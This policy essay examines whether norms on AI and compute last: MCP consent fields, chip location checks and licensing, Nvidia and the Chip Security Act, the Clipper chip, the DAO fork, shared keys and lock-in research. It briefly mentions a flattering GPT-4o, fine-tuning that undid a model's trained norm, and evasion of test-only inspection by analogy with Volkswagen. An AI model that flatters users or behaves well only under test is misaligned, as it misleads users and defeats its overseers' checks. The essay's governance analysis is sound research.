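The cases in this section support part of the argument. Norms seem to keep their original strength unless somebody pushes hard to change them. Human approval has been a recommendation in MCP since 2024, and robots.txt has been voluntary since 1994. Companies that have built products around the freedom to skip a confirmation have a reason to oppose a rule requiring one.

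But several norms became stronger long after a technology was in general use. Web encryption became nearly universal more than twenty years after the web began. MCP banned unsolicited prompts when developers were already downloading it hundreds of millions of times a month. California gave a privacy signal legal force when almost everyone already had a browser. In each case, a browser maker, a group of maintainers or a state had the power to make others comply.

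Early rules can also be wrong. MCP's maintainers added a feature for long-running tasks in November 2025 and had to redesign it after companies used it. If a detailed consent rule had been written in 2024, it might have required a pop-up for every tool call, even a harmless weather check, and users would soon have learned to click "yes" without reading. Mueller and Yoo list premature standards among the drawbacks of moving fast.

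It therefore seems more urgent to put certain fields into the messages early than to settle every rule about them. If each purchase message includes a signed approval and a maximum amount, a bank or regulator can decide later what to demand. Without those fields, somebody first has to persuade thousands of companies to change their software. The first payment protocols included such fields before many people used agents to shop. As of July 2026, MCP had no standard field for a spending limit, so developers who wanted one had to build it into the application or rely on the company that takes the payment.

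## Do norms built into AI chips and data centres last?

A developer can ignore a protocol's advice about consent, but nobody can train a leading AI model without thousands of specialised chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why this dependence on chips appeals to regulators: large training runs need so much electricity that they are hard to hide, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and the number of calculations a chip performs is a rough guide to how capable a model it can train. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the manufacture of advanced processors, so a government would have to persuade very few firms to get a norm into most new AI chips.

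Hardly any AI chips enforce built-in norms yet, so the evidence on how long such norms would last comes mostly from designs, a bill in the US Congress, and the Clipper chip of the 1990s.

### What a chip or a data centre could enforce

Usage reporting is the furthest along. Companies that rent out computing power already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how much power they draw, because they need the figures for billing. A chip could also keep its own count. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters for the calculations it performs, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and firmware can reach them. (Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device.)

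Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Another proposal would therefore let a chip communicate at full speed only within an approved group, and at less than one gigabyte per second with any other chip. However, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents and ordinary internet connections. If that method keeps improving, developers could train large models despite the limit, even if it still worked as designed.

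The strictest proposal is a licence that must be renewed. The chip holds a digitally signed licence with an expiry date, and in one version the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. There is a precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. A more elaborate design by the researcher James Petrie would put thousands of locks across the chip, each able to stop an essential circuit. Ten thousand locks, at up to 40,000 transistors each, would take up about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

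Location checks are the proposal closest to becoming law, and they need less new hardware than the others.

### How a chip can show where it is

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a check that relies on signal delay. It needs "landmark" servers, which a trusted company runs at known locations.

1. The chip maker gives each chip its own secret key and updates the firmware so that the chip can answer a landmark server.
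2. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the chip can't have prepared its answer in advance because the number is new.
4. The server stops the clock and works out how far away the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

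maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China, provided that its key is still secret and still inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the true limit is probably nearer 500 kilometres, but a careful inspector would use the larger figure.

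A slow reply reveals much less about the chip's location. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, a circle that includes Beijing, or it could be nearby on a bad connection. Even a 5-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi wouldn't rule out southern China, so the landmark servers have to be close together near any border that worries the inspector.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the check would cost under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size. But the check can't locate a chip in transit, because it works only once somebody has installed and connected the chip. A determined smuggler might also interfere with the timing or with a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore combine the check with a register of chips and with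 inspections.

People can fool inspectors too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included dummy servers for inspectors to look at. Avellar and Grunewald suggest another test, in which an official picks a chip at random and gives its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or similar office.

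### Silicon, firmware and servers

A location check depends on parts that different people control and that last for different lengths of time.

| Part | Example | Who can change it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | The chip's identity key | Nobody, once the factory has made the chip | The life of the chip |
| Firmware | The program that answers the landmark server | Whoever holds the key that signs updates, usually the chip maker | Until the next update |
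| Servers | Landmarks, licence renewals | The company that runs them, or a government that can give it orders | As long as someone keeps them running |

When an H100 starts up, it uses keys fused into the chip at the factory to check that its firmware has a valid signature. The permanent part of the hardware therefore mostly determines who may write the rules, while the rules themselves are in firmware that the key holder can replace. A buyer would learn more about how long a location check will last from Nvidia's update policy than from inspecting the chip.

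Permanence is also a drawback when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes unsafe because, as Ansari points out, owners then have to replace the hardware. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk.

The effect of neglect depends on the design. If the company running the landmark servers lost interest, nobody would check where the chips were, and the chips would keep working. If a licensing office closed, its chips would become very slow, and their owners would complain the same day. Licensing is therefore much better protected against neglect, but no better protected against a change of mind, because the office could issue every chip a fifty-year licence without touching any hardware. Chip owners would know about the new licences, but the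 public might not.

### Who would hold the keys?

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out an early version of these ideas in January 2024, in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. They argued that chip makers could build on security features that many AI chips already had. According to Ansari, they estimated that full development would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If the work had begun when the report appeared, the controls would have become widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032.

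Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) later proposed a more ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would monitor everything going in and out. It could confirm, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, perhaps by stopping the chip if the owner failed to install an update every three months. The design would be open for anyone to inspect. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers retrofits and firmware changes as well as new chips.

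Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. If the owner holds the key, the rule is little more than a promise the owner makes to itself. If several states must sign every update, even the most powerful of them would struggle to cancel the agreement alone. But because updates are compulsory, the signatories, if they agreed, could change the rule on every working chip within three months, which they couldn't do with a bridge. Petrie and colleagues also concede that a state able to make chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the second processor.

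*Resourced Authority* (2026) locates authority in the key that signs licences, and suggests that a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives could hold it. In its design, the key holder issues each new licence slowly and over a network, while the chip applies the current one immediately and offline. If a regulator held the key, a power cut at its office would not stop a hospital's AI system while the system's licence was still valid.

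*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments go further and require future chips to prove their location to function. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states would refuse to depend on hardware that a foreign government could disable. Sharing the key among states might ease that concern, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

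### Nvidia's case against kill switches

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The original bill would have required exported chips to carry "mechanisms that implement location verification".

The proposal soon caused trouble for Nvidia in China. In late July, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip it sold there. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded on 5 August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which stated that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. Reber was also arguing against proposals in Washington. According to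 TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, Nvidia preferred secure software features under the user's control to permanent flaws in hardware.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying this, but its security argument against a shutdown circuit is sound. If attackers learned to trigger the circuit, no update could remove it, and the same model of chip might be running in thousands of buildings. The argument is weaker against a location check, which can't switch anything off and which Nvidia could correct through firmware. Reber cited the Clipper chip as a historical warning, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*.

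### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip scrambled telephone calls using a secret method designed by the National Security Agency. Each chip had its own key, and the government planned to keep a copy in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other at the Treasury Department. Investigators with legal authority would combine the halves to listen to a call.

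The designers built the norm into tamper-resistant hardware. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data that would let investigators recover the key for that conversation, and the receiving chip wouldn't work unless the block passed a test. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the test relied on a checksum of only 16 bits. A computer needed about 65,536 attempts on average to find a fake block that passed, and the caller would then have strong encryption that the police couldn't open. The checksum was part of the chip, so a software update couldn't repair the phones the government had already bought.

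Few private customers wanted the Clipper chip. The standard was voluntary, other companies sold encryption without a spare key for the government, and anyone could get the free encryption program PGP. Civil liberties groups and much of the industry objected to the idea. By 1996 the government had abandoned Clipper and was promoting other ways to keep copies of people's keys.

The norm stayed built into the Clipper chips, but few people bought them. Other hardware controls could fail the same way if customers can decline to buy the hardware, although AI chips differ from Clipper in two ways. In 1994, a person who distrusted Clipper could download a free alternative, whereas a company that distrusts Nvidia in 2026 has to find another supplier of chips that are in high demand. A chip's approximate location is also far less private than a telephone call.

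### What Congress had done by December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026, but its version no longer required a check inside the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition of "chip security mechanism" that includes "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department would choose among the permitted methods and have a year after the law passed to impose one, so the bill could become law without embedding anything in a chip. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

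That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm the story.

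Foster wants his bill to pass, but other evidence supports him. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype of the delay check for the H100, and that Nvidia confirmed it was developing the technology. In December 2025, three months before the association's statement, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country the chips are in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool uses server data and communication delays.

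Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia's customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. At the time, the tool covered just over 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold.

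IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to give a closed-door interview to the House the next day and to testify in the Senate on 3 December. The timing suggests that Nvidia acted partly to show Congress that it could police itself. Nvidia can also withdraw the requirement on its own, and neoclouds would notice but would be unlikely to complain.

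McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Huang would not or could not tell a Senate hearing how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting them to China. Huang said he hadn't known of any diversion at the time. Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. The list was a norm declared in words that bound only Nvidia's own sales staff, and Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other customers.

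A location check might have revealed any Megaspeed chips that ended up in China, but it would not have detected Chinese companies using chips in south-east Asia over the internet. The administration addressed that problem separately on 16 November, with a rule that stops China from renting large quantities of the chips it is forbidden to buy. The rule also requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

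On the day of the hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, for the first time backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House had approved its version in July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but Congress had not passed a final one by 5 December. The Chip Security Act was among the bills being considered for inclusion. McGuire expected Congress to pass several export measures by the end of the year, including one that would write the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. That guaranteed minimum is shorter than the time Anthropic's promise to pause lasted.

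### Does slow replacement make a norm last?

Owners can't just replace all the chips in a data centre, so a norm built into the hardware should last for years after its makers abandon it. How many years depends on how fast the industry is growing. If, as an illustration, every chip works for five years and a manufacturer stops including a norm in new ones, the share of all computing power in use that carries the norm would shrink as follows.

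| Years after the norm leaves new chips | Share still covered if sales of computing power are steady | Share if they double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% |

In the growing industry, the norm loses more than half its coverage in the first year and remains only on the oldest chips. The developers of the most capable models would probably be the first to escape it. Growth also helps a new norm spread faster. If the manufacturer added one to every new chip, it would cover 52% of computing power after one year and 77% after two.

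Older chips remain a problem for anyone adding a norm. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that current chips lack licensing and limits on combining chips, and that manufacturers can't add them later unless the right firmware is already there. It predicts that this gap will last as long as those chips do. If thousands of registered chips stopped responding to location checks at once, though, the authorities would know something was wrong even before they knew where the chips had gone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on licences and limits on combining chips now, alongside the more secure designs that will take longer.

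A norm written into firmware may not last as long as the hardware, since a chip maker can change the firmware in machines that have years of life left. Outsiders would find such a change hard to detect unless the code were open or they could test the chips themselves. A government could require the maker to keep the norm, but the norm would then be only as durable as the law, and the next administration may want a different one.

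Rival suppliers are a slower threat. Customers are locked in to Nvidia for now because they have built their software around its chips and few factories can make anything comparable. Ansari warns that supply may not stay this concentrated. The most thorough controls still need years of research, and by the time they are ready, buyers may be able to get chips elsewhere.

The controls themselves could speed this up. China summoned Nvidia over features that the company insisted did not exist, when the Chip Security Act was only a proposal. A real shutdown mechanism would give every government outside the key-holding group a reason to pay for its own chips, even slower ones. Foster plans to propose a law in 2027 that would come close to creating such a mechanism, by requiring an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect. A location report is a much smaller demand on a foreign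 buyer than a licence that Washington could refuse to renew. It doesn't stop anyone from running a model, so buyers may put up with it for longer.

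## Can a norm be made hard to rewrite, and at what cost?

Anthropic's managers can rewrite the company's policies, MCP's maintainers can rewrite the protocol, and whoever holds Nvidia's signing keys can replace the firmware on its chips. Similarly, a parliament that passes a law can usually repeal it, and so can the next one. Lawyers and political scientists have long studied how people with the power to change a rule can make it harder for themselves and their successors to do so.

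### Parchment barriers

James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, doubted that a written list of rights would restrain a majority determined to ignore it. He called such lists "parchment barriers". *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) quotes Madison's contemporary Roger Sherman, who thought that no bill of rights had ever bound a supreme power "longer than the honeymoon of a new married couple" unless the rulers had an interest in keeping it. Madison preferred to arrange the government so that powerful people would have their own reasons to defend the rules. Levinson points out that this works only if the arrangement is stable, and that Madison never explained what would keep it stable.

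In 1991 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished two reasons to believe a commitment. Either the person who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes, or she will have no choice. Ulysses knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Anthropic's promise to pause depended on the company still wanting to keep it, because no outside party had signed it as a contract that a court could enforce.

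A controller can gain from losing some of its power. England's kings often failed to repay their loans, and concern for their reputation didn't stop them. Levinson recounts Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that this changed after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament took control of the Crown's finances and the judges became independent. The Crown could no longer easily cheat its lenders, so they began to charge lower interest and the government could borrow more. AI companies might benefit in a similar way. Several say they would pause if the others did, and if all of them could make that promise binding, each could rely on the rest.

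Politicians often bind themselves by giving a decision to another body, such as an independent central bank that can refuse to cut interest rates before an election. The economics blog Money and Banking explains that a promise about future policy is credible only if institutions make it hard for later policymakers to break.

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call a rule entrenched when something makes it harder to change. A rule can last without being entrenched. Laws against murder have survived for centuries, mostly because people still want them. Anthropic has likewise kept its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons since May 2025, and as far as outsiders can tell, it still wants them. Nobody will know how firmly they are entrenched until the company wants to drop them.

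Lawyers usually look for entrenchment in formal rules, such as the large majorities needed to amend a constitution. Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians can also entrench a policy without such rules. Congress could repeal Social Security, the American state pension, by an ordinary vote. But President Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that "no damn politician" could scrap it, and the millions of people who came to depend on it became its powerful defenders. Agent protocols could become entrenched in the same way. If banks rely on a user's signed approval to settle disputed charges, they will fight a proposal to remove that field, making it harder to remove even though the maintainers' formal powers haven't changed.

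The technique also works for self-serving purposes. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply limited collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which generally supported Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. An AI company could similarly support a safety rule mainly because its smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

### The DAO

In 2016, a group of programmers tried to build an investment fund that nobody controlled. The fund, called The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation), ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, or ledger that thousands of computers copy and update together. It was a "smart contract", a program that carries out financial agreements automatically, and it let investors pool ether, Ethereum's currency, and vote on which projects to fund. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, about 11,000 people put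 in 12.7 million ether, worth about $150 million and equal to 14% of all ether in existence. Investors could read on The DAO's website that the code took precedence over the site's explanations if the two conflicted.

An investor who disliked the fund's decisions could "split" from it and take her share into a new child fund. The program contained a mistake in the order of its steps:

1. An investor asks to split.
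2. The DAO sends her ether to the child fund.
3. The DAO records that she no longer has a share.

On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a program that repeatedly requested payment from the DAO, each time before the DAO had recorded the previous payment. The DAO kept paying because its records still showed the attacker's full share. Vitalik Buterin, who had created Ethereum but not the DAO, announced the attack the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016).

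The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $60 million. Someone claiming to be the attacker then published an open letter saying he had "rightfully claimed" the money by using a feature of the code (Fortune, 2016). The DAO's own terms gave this argument some support. But the program also made anyone who split wait about 27 days before withdrawing, which gave the community time to respond.

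Fortune (2016) later reported that a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to take the ether back by exploiting the code themselves, and partly succeeded. The remaining option was a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's software that would move the ether by force. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make that decision, so the developers asked the community. In an online vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% of the vote favored the fork, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. The developers used the result to choose the default setting in the most popular version of the software, and each operator could still select the other option.

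The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that it had moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract that refunded investors. About 85% of miners, the operators who add new entries to the ledger, were working on the new version. The software made one transfer that Ethereum's normal rules would have forbidden, rather than rewinding everyone's transactions to June.

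A minority refused to install the change. They thought a ledger was useful because no majority could alter it, and that the attacker's transactions should therefore stand, however unfair they were. They kept the old chain running, which became known as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned it on both chains. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) said the foundation would put its resources into the new chain but had never opposed people running others.

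Ethereum Classic's supporters rejected a public rewrite of the ledger and kept its rules, but they lost most of the miners whose work protected it. This made the ledger much easier for thieves to rewrite. In 2019 and 2020, attackers rented enough computing power to overpower the remaining miners and rewrote recent parts of the ledger several times.

Buterin told VICE that the fork did not mean every future incident would justify another. That position was tested in November 2017, when a user accidentally disabled a program that many digital wallets depended on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. The program's developers proposed another exceptional change to release the money. In a vote the following April, about 55% opposed the change and 39% supported it, and the proposal did not go ahead.

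Control of Ethereum was dispersed, so users could override the code whenever enough of them agreed. The two cases suggest that they agreed only when a loss affected a large part of the community. The frozen wallets held about half a percent of all ether, compared with 14% for the DAO. Even the successful rewrite took a month of public argument, whereas one person changed Grok's prompt overnight. Control was also less dispersed than one would expect from the number of computers, because a few developers wrote the fork and set the default, and a few exchanges decided which versions of ether people could easily trade.

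### Four ways to bind a controller

AI developers and governments have several ways to make a norm harder to rewrite, and each leaves somebody free to change it.

| Remedy | Whom it binds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties hold the keys | Any key holder acting alone | Enough holders agree, or one government can give them all orders |
| Publishing the weights | The developer, as to copies already released | Anyone can alter her own copy |
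| Public change records with outside audit | A controller that fears exposure | The records are incomplete, or nobody punishes what they reveal |
| A law against removing a safeguard | People and companies within reach of the courts | Investigators miss the violation, or legislators repeal the law |

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, already uses shared keys to protect a master key. It assigns seven volunteers to each of two sites, and at least three of them must take part before anyone can use the master key. This method can cause delays. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a session because a safe wouldn't open.

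How well shared keys work depends on how many signatures a change requires. Suppose each key holder decides independently, with a 20% chance of agreeing to a harmful change, such as letting agents spend money without asking, and an 80% chance of agreeing to a change that corrects a mistake.

| Signatures required | Chance that a harmful change passes | Chance that a needed correction passes |
|---|---|---|
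| 1 of 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring three signatures out of five prevents more harmful changes than a single controller does, and also lets more needed corrections through. Requiring all five makes the norm almost impossible to weaken, but it also blocks two-thirds of needed corrections. The benefit depends heavily on the signers being independent. If all five are companies in one country and its government can order them to sign, the chance of a harmful change is the chance that the government wants it. A shared commercial interest, like the one among MCP's maintainers, also makes signers less independent.

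A key also matters only if something checks the signature. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can delete the program that checks signatures, which is one reason proposals for shared keys have focused on chips. Inside a company, a technical requirement for two signatures might have prevented the overnight edit to Grok's prompt, which bypassed xAI's review process.

Publishing a model's weights binds the developer in a different way. If a company releases an honest model and later wants a less frank one, it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. It also can't fix any faults in those copies. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's flattery within days because it controlled every copy in use. If it had published those weights, people could still be running the flattering version today.

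Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's power to revise every copy, but it doesn't create the need for agreement that slowed Ethereum's rewrite. Thousands of people hold copies in both cases, but Ethereum's users need one another. If one of them changes the rules on her own computer, she has a private ledger that nobody else accepts, so she must persuade others before the change is useful. A person who strips a safeguard from an open model can use the result immediately, whatever everyone else does. Open weights therefore suit a norm that users want to keep, such as honesty towards the person running the model, far better than one meant to protect other people from that user.

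Public change records have worked well for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Companies that issue certificates list them in public logs designed so that nobody can quietly delete an entry. In 2015, Google found in these logs that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own domains without permission. After further failures came to light, Chrome had stopped trusting all of Symantec's old certificates by late 2018. The logs mattered because a browser maker could respond to what they exposed by cutting Symantec off from most of the web.

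An AI developer could publish a short digital fingerprint of the weights, system prompt and filters in use at any given time. If the fingerprint changed, outsiders would know that something was different, but not what. An auditor with access to the old and new versions would still have to test them. The fingerprint would also have to cover everything that affects behaviour. xAI published Grok's prompts, but the next failure came from separate code that the prompts didn't show.

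Laws can add a penalty that doesn't depend on customers. California's privacy law did this for Global Privacy Control, and US law has long banned carmakers from fitting devices that defeat emissions controls. Volkswagen broke that ban with software that recognised an official test and turned the controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company eventually paid more than $20 billion in American penalties and settlements, enough to make most controllers hesitate. But it had been selling the cars for about six years when regulators publicly accused it in 2015, after researchers in West Virginia found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI inspector who uses only a standard set of prompts could miss violations in the same way the emissions testers did.

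A law against removing safeguards works much better alongside records and tests, because it cannot be enforced without them, and records do little unless someone can punish the violations they reveal. Neither the law nor the records would stop a legislature that wanted to abolish the norm.

### Rules that leave nothing to argue about

Making a norm impossible to change also makes it impossible to correct. In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo discuss how hard it is to apply the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but people could disagree about a pushchair, or a Second World War tank that stands there as a memorial. If the rule is written, people who want the memorial can make their case to the council or a judge. A barrier that opens only for pedestrians would keep the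 tank out regardless of their reasons.

Mireille Hildebrandt bases her objection to code on this difference. As Ződi and Bódig explain, she thinks modern law depends on written text, which people can read in conflicting ways. This gives them a chance to dispute what a rule means before an official applies it, a stage that code skips. Hildebrandt wants designers to build opportunities for dispute into technical systems, an approach she calls "legal protection by design".

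Laurence Diver, a legal scholar, makes a related argument in his 2021 book *Digisprudence*. He compares code to an extreme form of legalism, in which people must follow a rule exactly as written and have no say in what it means. He thinks designers should have to meet standards similar to those we expect of legislators. For example, software should let people see where a rule came from and what it is for, and give them a way to challenge it. It should sometimes also delay a rule so that people have time to object before it takes effect. The DAO's 27-day wait did this, although its designers hadn't added it for that purpose.

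Roger Brownsword worries more about how losing a choice affects people. A driver who obeys a speed limit can do so because she cares about the children near the school. If her car can't exceed the limit, she drives at the same speed, but her reasons no longer make any difference. Brownsword fears that as a society controls more behaviour this way, people will get less practice in deciding what is right. This seems a serious worry for a whole society. It seems a weak reason to remove any particular barrier, since few people feel morally diminished by, for example, being unable to withdraw money from someone else's bank account.

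Ződi and Bódig reply that code mostly moves the choice to other people rather than abolishing it. When a golf club drops its penalties for driving off the path and uses carts that can't leave it, the rule guides whoever is responsible for the carts' settings instead of the players. Designers, owners and managers still make decisions that other people can judge and the law can regulate. They also point out that much ordinary law already works like this. Safety rules for buildings and factories tell a few professionals exactly what to do, and everyone else just finds that the building has a fire exit.

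They are right about who is responsible, but a golfer stuck on the wrong path still needs a way to reach the person who chose it. Ződi and Bódig cite the European Union's Digital Services Act as one legal solution. It requires online platforms to run a complaints procedure and give reasons for their decisions, although the platforms still write most of the rules. Similarly, a payment company that blocks unconfirmed purchases could keep the block and give customers a person to call when it stops an urgent purchase.

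Hildebrandt's objection applies less directly to norms trained into a model. A language model can consider whether a pushchair counts as a vehicle, and Anthropic's constitution relies on Claude to use this kind of judgment. But a model is much less accountable than a judge. A court publishes its reasoning, and a higher court can overrule it, whereas a model might interpret a rule millions of times a day in private conversations, with no appeal and no guarantee that it will decide the same way twice. Chesterman accepts that a rational answer will be enough for many questions, but argues that for others the answer may matter less than how someone reached it and whom the public can hold to account.

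### Freezing a mistake

Rules written early can preserve the assumptions of their time. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson warns that premature regulation can lock in early designs and protect established companies. He cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky decided to leave the state rather than comply. He also describes how agencies' rules become outdated because revising them is so slow and legally risky that officials avoid it.

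Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws, such as those on fraud and contracts, and let judges adapt them case by case. This approach is easier to correct than a detailed AI statute or a rule built into silicon. But courts act only after someone has been harmed and can afford to sue. A user whose agent spends $12 without permission is unlikely to sue, even if the same agent has done this to a million people.

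*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers whether AI could preserve a norm for far longer than any legal system has lasted. Its subject is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and later generations read the founding documents differently. An AI system doesn't have to age, and its operators could store many copies, use error-correcting codes to repair damaged data, and compare new versions with the originals. If people disagreed about what a constitution meant, they could consult a stored system that understood what the drafters had intended.

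Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and equipped it to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim this is feasible, not that it will happen or would necessarily be bad. Their argument requires AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended. Current training often falls short of that, as when 164 examples were enough to turn a model away from the shipping charter it had learned. Storing the weights perfectly would preserve such a failure too. The institution's defences against outside threats would also have to work without interruption for all that time.

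*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how beliefs could become entrenched without anyone intending it. Language models learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, who express them in the text that trains the next model. If users treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it partly reflects their own, they count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

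Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of users, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. Trust is how much weight one party gives another's stated opinion, where 1 means as much as its own and 0 means none. The group becomes permanently convinced of a wrong answer if:

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. Below the threshold, the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth.

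The condition looks easy to meet with millions of users, partly because the AI adds up their opinions as if each were separate evidence. If it instead gave all its users together only as much weight as one independent source, the first two terms would multiply to 1, and the group would lock in a mistake only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. In this model, the danger depends heavily on how developers combine what they learn from users.

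They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with different opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum. One question was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Another copy played a trusted expert that had read everyone's views. After repeated consultations (200 rounds on the Ginsburg question), the group's opinions moved close to one end of the scale on all four questions. The result held in eight runs, but the same model played both the people and the expert, so its leanings may have contributed. The simulated people also never encountered new evidence.

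For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. This variety declined over time among GPT-4 users but increased among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a decline after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

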